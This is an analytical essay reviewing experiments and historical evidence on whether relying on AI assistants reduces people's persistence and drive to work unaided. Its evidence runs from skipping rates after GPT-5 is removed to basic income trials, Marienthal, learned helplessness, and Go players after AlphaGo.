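AI can reduce effort by weakening incentives. To test whether using AI also changes what people want, researchers can give some people an assistant, take it away, and then offer them the same task for the same reward as people who never had one. If those who had the assistant put in less effort, the difference can't be due to the reward.

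Most experiments on losing an AI assistant measure only how well people perform afterwards. Liu and colleagues also counted the problems that participants declined to attempt. This makes their work the most direct test so far of whether AI weakens persistence, the tendency to continue with a hard task when free to stop.

### Giving up when the assistant disappears

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, participants worked through 12 practice problems with fractions, from sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone was given three test problems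 to do alone. The AI users knew that some problems would come without help, but not which ones.

The second experiment repeated the first with improvements. The third replaced fractions with multiple-choice questions about short reading passages, five for practice and three for the test. In all three experiments, participants could skip any problem by clicking a button. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and participants received $2.60 or $3.40 however many problems they solved.

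These are the results for the three test problems. In each pair, the first figure is for people who had just used AI and the second is for people who had not:

| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped | Solved | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 20% / 11% | 57% / 74% | 71% / 83% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 10% / 7% | 71% / 77% | 79% / 83% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 8% / 1% | 76% / 89% | 83% / 90% |

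The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But AI users who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 AI users, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group.

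In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues decided whom to exclude using three easy problems that everyone did before any AI was available. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, about 12% and 13%. The comparison group also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which disappeared before the test. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI users still solved fewer test problems (78% against 85%), but the difference in skipping was again not significant (7% against 5%). For fractions, then, the evidence that AI users did worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more.

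The reading experiment is better evidence of giving up. The AI users skipped about 20 of their 255 test questions, while the comparison group skipped two or three of 249. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passages in that time. Inability is a less likely reason for skipping here, because a poor reader can still pick one of four options, while someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions may have nothing to type. The difference remained when the researchers dropped the two AI users with the lowest scores.

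The instructions may have contributed to the gap, though. In the second and third experiments, the researchers encouraged the comparison group to take their time, and to use pen and paper for the fraction problems. They encouraged the AI group to use the AI and said it was fine to ask for answers. People just told to take their time may persist a little longer for that reason alone.

### How much of the gap comes from not trying

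The AI users in the first experiment skipped more problems than the comparison group, and they solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted, about 71% against 83%.

Skipping can explain at most 9 points of the 17-point gap between the groups' scores. If people had solved every problem they skipped, the AI users' score would have risen from 57% to 77% and the comparison group's from 74% to 85%, leaving a gap of 8 points. Skipping explains about 5 points if people would have solved skipped problems at the same rate as the ones they attempted, and none if they would have got all the skipped problems wrong. In the other two experiments, the upper limit is also about half the gap, at 3 points of 6 and 7 of 13.

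These figures are approximate because the published rates are rounded averages, and because Liu and colleagues state that they scored skips as wrong answers for the second experiment but give no rule for the others, so the calculation assumes the same one. People's choice of which problems to skip matters more, since someone who skips the hardest problem will look better on the rest. The AI users skipped more, so their 71% may overstate their capacity, and the true difference in capacity could be larger than calculated here.

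Skipping can reflect ability as well as motivation, although Liu and colleagues call it "a clear measure of motivation and persistence, independent of ability" because a wrong answer carried no penalty. A lucky guess earned no reward either, so a person who has no idea how to solve a problem may as well skip it. The comparison group had also just done a dozen problems by themselves, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three fraction problems in the test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice. A participant who had copied its answer from GPT-5 would have been less prepared to solve it the second time. Even if she could solve it, she would take longer, so skipping would save her more time. She could therefore skip more than someone in the comparison group while being just as willing to work.

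The flat pay gave both groups the same incentive during the test, so a difference in reward can't explain why the AI users skipped more. But it also meant that everyone could finish sooner for the same money, and that the experiments measured performance only at very low stakes, so some of the wrong answers could be careless. Paying a random half of each group a bonus for every correct test answer would have allowed the comparison of low and high stakes that separates lost drive from lost capacity.

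### People who ask for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI users how they had mainly used the assistant. Skipping was most common among those who had asked it for answers:

| Main use of the AI | People | Skipped | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 13% | 65% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 5% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 7% | 89% |
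| Comparison group | 277 | 7% | 77% |

Liu and colleagues warn that the differences between participants who asked the assistant for answers and those who asked for hints are not necessarily causal, since participants chose how to use it. A causal reading, in which asking for answers does the harm and asking for hints is safe, would fit the mathematics-practice trial in Turkey, where a tutor that withheld answers did little damage. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026) treat the differences as causal in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, a theoretical paper about keeping control of one's own reasoning when working with AI. They argue that because the groups did equally well on the easy problems at the start, the later difference came from how people used the tool "rather than from who used it".

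Three one-step sums are a poor test of how patient someone will be with longer ones. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although neither group had help from AI. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. By the same reasoning, some of those who asked for answers may have been in a hurry from the start.

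Researchers have to assign people to different ways of using AI to separate the effects of each from the traits of the people who would choose it. Lee, Yin and Jia did this with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Participants wrote a text like one they would write at work. Some wrote it without AI, some developed their own ideas with AI, and some had to copy and paste the AI's output. Everyone then wrote a second text without AI.

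According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, people who had copied the AI's text felt nearly 20% less ownership of the first text than those who had written without AI. They also rated the work nearly 10% less meaningful and scored nearly 10% lower on self-efficacy (their confidence that they could do the task without AI). Those who had collaborated with the AI differed little from those who had written without it. After the second text, the people who had copied still reported lower self-efficacy and found the work less meaningful.

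This is better evidence than the table above that the way people use AI matters, but it concerns how people felt, not whether they gave up. Everyone had to write the second text, so nobody had the chance to refuse. The people in the copying group also had not chosen to copy, whereas an employee who pastes in a routine email because she has something better to do may not feel that she has lost anything.

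### How unaided work feels afterwards

Penn State reports that the people who copied AI text enjoyed the first task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. When they went back to writing their own text, both ratings dropped sharply, and their satisfaction with the result fell to 21% below that of people who had written their own both times. Some of the drop may be sound judgement, since a hurried draft can look clumsy beside polished text from a machine. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks the early enjoyment makes employees reluctant to do the task manually.

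A larger set of experiments had similar results. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues, in which about 3,500 people wrote things such as a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. Once the people who had used ChatGPT were working alone, their reported intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their reported boredom rose by 20%. The researchers think people felt less connected to the work because they were not fully in charge of what they produced.

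Both sets of experiments rely on what people said about themselves. A bored manager may still write a careful performance review because she thinks it matters or because her own manager will read it. Her boredom makes it likely that her drive has weakened but doesn't show by how much. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, recorded what people did but not how they felt while doing it. An experiment that measured both could show whether the people who report the most boredom are also the ones who skip.

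### Working less when extra effort achieves less

Professional illustrators also do less work when they have AI, but in their case there is good evidence that a changed incentive is the cause. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use an image generator and the other 51 again worked without one. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

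Access to AI led artists to stop working 24 minutes earlier on average. Those who used it reached a quality within 15 minutes that had taken them an hour by hand. After about an hour with AI, however, further work hardly improved the picture, whereas work by hand had kept improving it for about two hours. Average quality rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. But 36% of the illustrators produced a worse picture than before, and most of them had also spent less time on it.

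Chen and colleagues used videos of the artists at work to have experts rate each picture at 15-minute intervals. They could then compare each artist's decision to stop or continue with how much the picture had improved in the previous 15 minutes. Artists were more likely to stop when the improvement had been small, and this relationship was similarly strong with and without AI. They were as willing as ever to exchange time for quality, but AI had changed how much quality they gained for their time. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* is therefore a misleading title if motivation means drive.

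The artists had AI available when they stopped early, so the experiment can't show how they would behave after losing it. The same method could test this by having them draw a third picture by hand, with the same prizes on offer. If they stopped at a point where they would once have carried on, their drive would have weakened.

The most striking reports of people avoiding work without AI are about software developers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays experienced developers to record how long they spend on their own open-source projects. Each developer lists their planned tasks, and METR randomly decides which ones they may use AI for. In a study with data from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a new study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but had trouble running it because developers didn't want to risk having to work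 without AI.

More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish a task once METR had ruled out AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Another avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and said that being told to do it without AI would "feel so painful". At METR's rate of $50 an hour, this developer would have earned $1,000 for 20 hours instead of $100 for 2, so the higher pay did not make up for the extra work.

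METR collected new data when it tried to repeat its experiment, but judged the data unreliable. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem by saying that METR could not repeat the experiment because developers refused to take part. METR said the problem seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off. METR thinks the main reason for developers' reluctance was that they now expect AI to speed them up more, and believes AI probably was speeding them up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

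If METR is right, most of these developers were responding to an incentive. They were still interested in their projects, so they wanted to keep the tasks out of the study and do them faster with AI. But some of the reluctance may be less reasonable. METR's first study found that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, so some may be avoiding unaided work to save time that AI doesn't save. METR has suggested paying higher rates in future, which would also help show how strong the reluctance is, because a developer who refuses $50 but accepts $150 is willing to work without AI if the pay is high enough.

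A similar reluctance may appear among students. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had to study with traditional resources dropped out more than people who could use a language model. The paper takes this as a sign that being denied the model had "undermined motivation to persist". Most of the people who left cited illness or scheduling conflicts. Even if these were polite excuses, they may have been disappointed with the group they were placed in and found it easy to leave an experiment that others seemed to be enjoying more.

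### Why unaided work might come to seem harder

Researchers have suggested several ways using AI could make people less willing to work without it, and the experiments support some better than others. Liu and colleagues propose that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that a minute of arithmetic feels long after a dozen answers that arrive in seconds. Each use of AI then makes the next unaided task seem like more work, which makes it more tempting to use AI again. This is one way the felt burden of studying could double for the learner in the earlier example.

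One of METR's developers compared the feeling of working without AI to crossing a city on foot when "more used to taking an Uber". But a person can dislike walking because it is slower than a taxi, without any change in what feels normal. Liu and colleagues did not measure how long participants expected a problem to take. They could test the effect of speed by slowing the assistant down. If people who waited a minute for each answer later persisted as well as the comparison group, the speed of the answers probably caused the loss of persistence.

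Their other proposal is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, and so give up too early. According to expectancy-value theory, this loss of self-efficacy would be enough to reduce effort. Lee and colleagues provide direct evidence of such a loss, since their participants became less confident after copying a single text. The participants were professionals, who are unlikely to have forgotten how to write in less than half an hour, so their belief in their capacity must have fallen while the capacity stayed much the same. Nobody tested whether they would then have chosen to write less.

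A third possibility is that people lose their sense of ownership. *The convergence paradox*, a theoretical paper on creative work with AI, cites experiments in which people felt less ownership of a text they had produced with AI, even when they formally claimed authorship. The feeling returned only as they contributed more to the work themselves. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that giving people a passive role early in creative work can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the result, and that better writers may suffer more.

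*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people found less meaning in a creative task, and were less willing to put effort into it, when they believed that AI rather than a human had done the creative work. The work was identical in both cases, so neither lost practice nor a habit of getting fast answers can explain the difference. In a summary for Brookings, which covers samples from the Netherlands and the United States, the researchers suggest that weaker motivation may be one reason AI has not yet raised productivity across whole economies as much as experiments would predict. They note that their experiment doesn't test this directly.

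A sense of ownership over the work can't explain much of the fraction results, because few people care whether their answer to 3/4 ÷ 1/2 expresses who they are. If AI reduces persistence in both arithmetic and writing, it may do so for different reasons.

The last explanation is boredom by contrast. Working with AI is often enjoyable, so the same work may seem dull without it, even if it is no slower or harder than it used to be. This fits the rise in boredom in the experiments Braun describes and the rise and fall in enjoyment that Penn State reports. Contrast would also explain some of the skipping after GPT-5 disappeared, since people who have just lost something useful may be annoyed. The researchers also took away the comparison group's sidebar of three worked examples, but that is a much smaller disappointment.

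The work left to people could also become more boring if AI takes over the tasks they enjoy. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks and used language models to extend the ratings to about 10,000 more. AI appeared more likely to be able to do, or greatly speed up, the tasks that workers associated with happiness or a sense of agency. An employee whose firm automates the part of her job she liked may look unmotivated at the rest, even though she would have been just as unenthusiastic about it before.

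### How long the reluctance lasts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests given minutes after people used AI. Liu and colleagues tested participants right after removing the assistant and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The whole experiment by Lee and colleagues took 20 to 30 minutes. A brief effect could still matter if people use AI every day, because it might build up or because they would seldom be free of the effect. But it could also shrink as they get used to switching between working with and without AI.

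If people find working alone boring only in contrast to working with AI, the boredom should fade once they get used to working alone again. A loss of self-efficacy might last until they succeed at something by themselves. In the writing experiment, writing one text without AI was not enough to restore it.

The best experiment with a delayed test found no sign that people had stopped trying. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. The students with access to AI enjoyed the session 11% more and scored 7 percentage points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later, all the students took another test and wrote another essay, both without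 AI. Those who had been given access to AI in the first session still scored 4 points higher on the test, and graders gave their essays higher marks.

Writing an essay by hand takes some effort, so a serious loss of drive would probably have lowered the students' marks. But these students might have kept trying, when the people on Prolific did not, for several reasons. The researchers told them that their payment depended on how well they did, which may have motivated them more than a flat fee would. Most of the AI users had also worked with the AI, typically by asking it to explain concepts. The 9% who had it do the work for them lost their advantage by the following week, although they too chose how to use it. The students had also used AI for only a single session, so they had little to recover from.

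Other studies that ran longer or had less alarming results are harder to compare, because few of the researchers were asking what people would do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which 117 people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT improved their essays but monitored their own work less, and the researchers detected no difference in intrinsic motivation. The paper also describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. The delay was long for this research, but the test measured what students remembered, not whether they were still willing to study.

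Some studies find that motivation rises:

- Lu, Yao and colleagues, in *Can GenAI help undergraduate students become independent writers?*, followed 61 Chinese undergraduates who received feedback from AI during a writing programme, and found that their interest in writing increased.
- *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity on primary school students* reports that children who read about science with AI support became more motivated to read for its own sake than children who did the usual activity. All of them attended one school, and the researchers did not assign them at random.
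- In a survey of Chinese students of the humanities and social sciences, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) found that 65% thought AI had made them more motivated to learn and 13% thought it had made them less so.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which people lose access to an assistant. A child can enjoy reading more because she has an AI to discuss the book with, and enjoy it less than before if someone takes the AI away. The students in the survey were judging their motivation while AI was available to them. The results do count against the idea that using AI automatically drains people's interest in a subject. The AI in the writing programme gave feedback on the students' own work, and the children still did the reading.

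The longest study here followed people for six months, but it can't show that they lost either capacity or drive. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute in three waves of 21, 36 and 23 people, with some participants changing between waves. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, while participants became less confident that they could prove an answer to a hard problem correct.

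Participants' confidence declined over the course of the study, but confidence is closer to self-efficacy than to skill. The study also reports accuracy falling from 95% to 48%, but this compares the easiest of four mathematical problems with the hardest, not the first wave with the last, so it isn't evidence of deskilling. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group and ran no tests of statistical significance, so they can't attribute even the decline in confidence to AI, and they describe their results as exploratory. Participants may also have become more realistic after six months of chances to catch ChatGPT making mistakes. A person who doubts that she can check an answer might stop trying, or she might take more care.

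## Whether drive lasts in people whose effort is not needed

Most experiments on losing an AI assistant end within an hour, and participants return to jobs and courses where their effort still counts. The passengers in *WALL-E* have no such work, and the film's premise is that drive fades once machines do everything. No real society has lived like that, so researchers can test this premise only in parts. A machine that did all the work could take away people's need to earn a living, their useful role, their control over what happens to them, and their chance of being the best at something. People have lost each of these before, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

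### Money without work

Many people work because they have to pay the rent. A guaranteed income might weaken their drive, but it can also show how much drive they had to begin with. Someone who quits as soon as the income starts may never have had any drive for that job.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied a programme in which two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, report on a smaller three-year trial in Germany, where the comparison group received no basic income.

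| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| People paid / comparison group | 1,000 / 2,000 | 107 / 1,580 |
| Participants | Aged 21–40, low household income | Aged 21–40, living alone, not unemployed |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Effect on employment | Down 4.1 percentage points | None detected |
| Effect on weekly hours | Down 1.3 | Down 1.3 |
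| Effect on study | None significant on degrees | About 3% more in training or education |

American recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the share who started one, though the researchers couldn't rule out a rise of up to 2.5 percentage points. So the money didn't lead to much new enterprise, but it didn't make recipients idle either. Individual earnings fell by about 5%.

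The German and American results differ less than they seem to. With only 107 recipients, Bernhard and colleagues could rule out only changes in employment larger than 5 percentage points in either direction, so employment could have fallen by as much as it did in the American study. Recipients also reported working fewer hours, although the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, one of the institutions involved, announced that "people do not work less".

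A small fall in work needn't mean a loss of drive, since an extra dollar of wages matters less to someone who already has $1,000 coming in. If that explains the whole fall, people should go back to work when the payments stop. In the American trial, recipients searched harder for jobs in the final year, and after the payments ended the employment gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated gap was still fairly large, and it had widened during the trial. Vivalt and colleagues say the widening would be consistent with growing detachment from the labour market, or with people gradually taking up other activities such as study.

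Neither trial removed the need for income. A person can't easily live on $12,000 a year in Dallas or Chicago, and everyone knew the payments would end. Alaska pays its residents a permanent dividend from oil revenue, and a study that Bernhard and colleagues cite found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. But the dividend is small ($1,606 in 2019). Large lottery prizes come closer to lasting security. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) followed Swedish lottery players and found a lasting but modest drop in winners' yearly earnings of about 1.1% of the prize, or roughly $1,100 a year for someone who won the equivalent of $100,000.

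All these people could still find an employer who wanted them. Their jobs also gave them colleagues, a routine and some status, any of which might have kept them working once the money mattered less.

### Oil states

In the Arab oil states, whole populations have lived on wealth that few of their members produce. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, estimated that no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force produced and distributed the oil wealth, although oil added 60 to 80% to national output. Governments passed the money on through public-sector jobs, free services and land purchases at inflated prices. The law also required foreign companies to sell through local agents, and a citizen could earn money by lending his name to a foreigner's business. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and the government shared it out, citizens would be in a similar position.

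Beblawi argued that such an economy creates a "rentier mentality", which he defined as a "break in the work-reward causation". People come to see income as a result of chance or position rather than work. He assumed this and offered little evidence for it. He wrote that civil servants' productivity was "understandably, not very high" and that they usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours, but he measured neither.

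Some of his own examples suggest people with plenty of drive. Kuwaiti land brokers invented a system of post-dated cheques that let speculators create their own credit, and then extended it to the stock market, "imaginatively – and dangerously". They put their energy into capturing oil money because that paid better than producing anything.

Later evidence for the mentality is mixed. Geoffrey Martin, writing about work in Kuwait, cites a newspaper's count of 1,084,000 days of sickness or absence among about 400,000 civil servants in the first half of 2014. That comes to about five and a half days per person per year, which would be unremarkable in many European civil services. Absence also has little bearing on Beblawi's complaint that people turned up and did very little.

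Hertog (2020), in *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, used surveys from the Gulf monarchies to test the idea of a rentier mentality. Many citizens showed rentier attitudes in concrete life choices, yet a disproportionate share also said they favoured hard work and competition. Hertog suggests that governments may have taught people to hold these beliefs in the abstract. A simpler possibility is that a person can sincerely value hard work and still prefer a secure government job to a worse-paid private one.

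*Employment and Career Motivation in the Arab Gulf States* (Kropf and Ramady, 2015) collects eleven studies of how Gulf nationals see their own work. Kropf and Ramady summarize that motivation often seems high at first, but that rigid hierarchy and *wasta*, the use of personal connections, then destroy it. This would be a real loss of drive, but its cause is a workplace where effort does not affect promotion, which could happen in a poor country too. The book's introduction, *Introduction and Overview* (2025), attributes the rentier mentality to incentives that would work the same way "anywhere in the world", but adds that the mentality has persisted despite government policies to change it.

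Saudi Arabia has since changed the incentives while continuing to live largely on oil. According to its Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development, the 2026 report *A Decade of Progress* found that the share of people unwilling to work fell from 49% in 2015 to 12% in 2025. Among men looking for work, the share who would consider only public-sector jobs fell from 60% to 10%. The ministry was reporting on its own policies, and behaviour seems to have changed less than people's answers. Callen, in *Have Saudi Labor Market Reforms Run Their Course?*, reports that the share of working-age Saudis with a job rose by nearly 10 percentage points, to 46%, and that some of the gain has recently reversed.

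Much of the increase came from women. Their participation in the labour force doubled to nearly 35% between 2017 and 2021, after the government let them drive and work without a male guardian's consent. In *Vision 2030 Reforms and Economic Outcomes in Saudi Arabia*, Callen warns that part of the rise may be an artefact of the official survey, which switched from home visits to telephone calls in 2020, so women may have begun to answer for themselves. Even so, many women who had stayed at home before the reforms evidently wanted to work. Anyone who judged their drive by their employment in 2015 would have underestimated it, because they lacked the opportunity to work.

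Decades of unearned income don't seem to have destroyed people's willingness to work where work was open to them and worth doing. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because there is no equivalent of Saudi Arabia without oil to compare it with.

### A village without its factory

Marienthal, a village south-east of Vienna, lost its textile factory at the start of the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described the result in *Marienthal* (1933), a book based on months of fieldwork in 1931 and 1932. About three quarters of the village's 478 families lived on unemployment relief. People who had complained of having no time now had the whole day free.

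The villagers did less with their free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, from 3,210 to 1,607, although the library had stopped charging for them. There were fewer borrowers, and the average borrower also read fewer books. The villagers let the park where they used to stroll become overgrown. Political life, once lively, declined. When the researchers asked people to record how they spent a day, one man accounted for most of his morning with the words "in the meantime, midday comes around".

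The villagers still knew how to read and mow grass after two years, so this is a clearer case of lost drive than most of the experiments with AI. But they had lost their wages as well as their work. Relief payments were tiny and ran out, and some families ate cats and dogs. People may stop reading because they are hungry or frightened, not because they feel useless.

Jahoda and her colleagues collected figures that make the problem worse. They sorted the families by attitude and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for the size of the household:

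| Attitude of the family | Average monthly income (schillings) |
|---|---|
| Unbroken | 34 |
| Resigned | 30 |
| In despair | 25 |
| Apathetic | 19 |

The poorer a family was, the worse its state of mind. Apathy may have led families to manage their affairs badly and become poorer, but it is at least as likely that poverty made them apathetic.

Comparing men and women in the village avoids part of this difficulty. Wives were as poor as their husbands, and many had lost factory jobs too, but they still had a household to run on almost no money. The researchers called them unpaid rather than workless. They secretly watched people walk down the main street and found that nearly two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about a sixth of the women. The women's days still had structure, while the men had trouble recalling how they had spent theirs.

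This suggests that having something necessary to do protected people even when they were just as poor as the others. It isn't conclusive, because women who had always done two jobs may have been used to hurrying, and a man with no reason to hurry may stop to talk without having lost interest in life. Jahoda later argued that, besides providing pay, a job structures people's time, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. A basic income can replace only the pay, which may be why the American and German recipients mostly kept their jobs.

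In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to everyone in the same municipality who had been unemployed for more than a year. In an evaluation by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, participants reported more structure in their days, more activity and a stronger sense of shared purpose than similar people who were still waiting for a place. Participants had received modern unemployment benefits beforehand, so destitution had not been holding them back. However, their incomes also rose, and the results rely largely on self-reports.

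### When effort makes no difference

People in Marienthal could do nothing to reopen the factory. Psychologists have also studied this loss of control on its own, at first in experiments on dogs.

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks in a harness and could end each shock by pressing a panel. Dogs in the second group received shocks of the same length, but nothing they did affected the shocks. Dogs in the third group received no shocks at this stage. A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier.

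| Earlier experience | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks it could stop | 2.6 | 0 |
| Shocks it could not stop | 7.3 | 6 |
| No shocks | 2.3 | 1 |

The first two groups had suffered equally, so pain alone can't explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs without control had learned that their actions had no effect, and carried this expectation into a new situation where it was false. The researchers called this learned helplessness. Later experiments produced a milder version in students by exposing them to loud noise they could not turn off.

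By 1976 Maier and Seligman were dividing learned helplessness into motivational, cognitive and emotional deficits. With the motivational deficit, animals made fewer attempts to escape. With the cognitive deficit, a dog that happened to jump the barrier and escape would often go back to enduring the shock on the next trial, as though it had learned nothing from its success. The emotional deficit began as distress and could end in something like depression.

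Helplessness involves a cognitive deficit as well as a motivational one. The cognitive deficit is a loss of capacity rather than drive, because the animal has become worse at learning what works. A helpless person might therefore do badly even when the stakes are high and she is trying. In a test that compared performance at ordinary and high stakes, that part of the damage would correctly be counted as lost capacity.

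In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of helplessness. They now argued that passivity is the default response to prolonged suffering, and that animals have to learn that they have control. Experiments on rats had traced the passivity to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of brainstem cells that releases serotonin during prolonged stress and suppresses attempts to escape. This happens whether or not the animal has control, but when it does, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets the brainstem cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats became passive even after shocks they had been able to stop.

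The revised theory matters for the worry about machines because it implies that people who have seldom controlled anything difficult could be passive the first time things go badly. On the original theory, they would first have to learn that their efforts were useless. Their condition would resemble never-skilling, except that they would lack the expectation that trying helps rather than a skill. This is an extrapolation from experiments on rats given electric shocks, and Maier and Seligman were not writing about the effects of comfort.

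People who rely on AI usually get good results whatever they do, which is nearly the opposite of receiving an inescapable shock. Experiments with free food are a closer comparison. Engberg and colleagues (1972) trained some pigeons to press a pedal for grain and gave others the same grain for free. The birds given free grain were later slower to learn to peck a key for food. The researchers called this "learned laziness" but put a question mark after the term. The birds may have been slow for some other reason, such as habits they had formed while waiting for grain.

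Animals sometimes work for food they could get for free. Jensen (1963) offered rats a dish of food in a cage where they had learned to get the same food by pressing a lever. Most kept pressing for at least some of their food, and rats with more practice pressed more. Later researchers found similar behaviour in many species. One explanation is that by working for food, an animal learns where it could eat if the free supply stopped. If people have a similar tendency, some will keep doing things for themselves that a machine could do, though Jensen's result suggests that this depends on having done them before.

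### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. People still play chess, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. This would be surprising if people played to be the best at chess or to find moves that nobody else could find. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many beginners, so the figure doesn't show that machines made chess more popular, but it does make it hard to believe that machines made people stop wanting to play.

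AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a later program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement must come from copying the machine's openings, but professionals who had given up would not have done the long study needed to learn them.

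The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, at the age of 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the world's number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that after losing to AI he could no longer enjoy the game. His prize money was the same as before and he could still beat nearly everyone alive, so he seems to have lost the desire to play rather than the rewards for playing. But he had other reasons to retire. He had fallen out with the Korean professional association, and in 2013, three years before he played AlphaGo, he had already spoken of retiring within three years. Champions can also lose interest without losing to a machine. Magnus Carlsen gave up his world chess title in 2022 because he was not motivated to play another championship match against a human.

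The loss also affects very few people. Only players near the top can lose the prospect of being the best, and AlphaGo took that prospect from perhaps a dozen people, including Lee. A club player has always known that thousands of others are better than she is, so one more superior opponent changes little.

Chess also bans machines during play, so a human's moves still decide the result. Most work has no such protection. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move, the international federation allows computers, and nearly all games in its top events now end in draws. A player who cares about winning can still play, but she has little left to contribute.

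### Proofs that someone else finds first

A tournament chess player can still win a game that a computer would have won faster, but once a person or an AI system has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. AI systems now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for years. This threatens mathematicians' rank and could also leave them without a useful role.

The change is too recent for the kind of record that exists for chess and Go, but specialists in one branch of mathematics have faced a rival far ahead of them before. In the 1970s, William Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He recalled in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that within a couple of years, mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out".

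Thurston thought many interesting questions in the subject remained within reach. He blamed himself in part for writing papers that outsiders found hard to follow. He also thought he had wrongly assumed that his colleagues wanted only answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn credit for their own theorems. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more effort on explaining his ideas and left more for others to prove, and that field grew.

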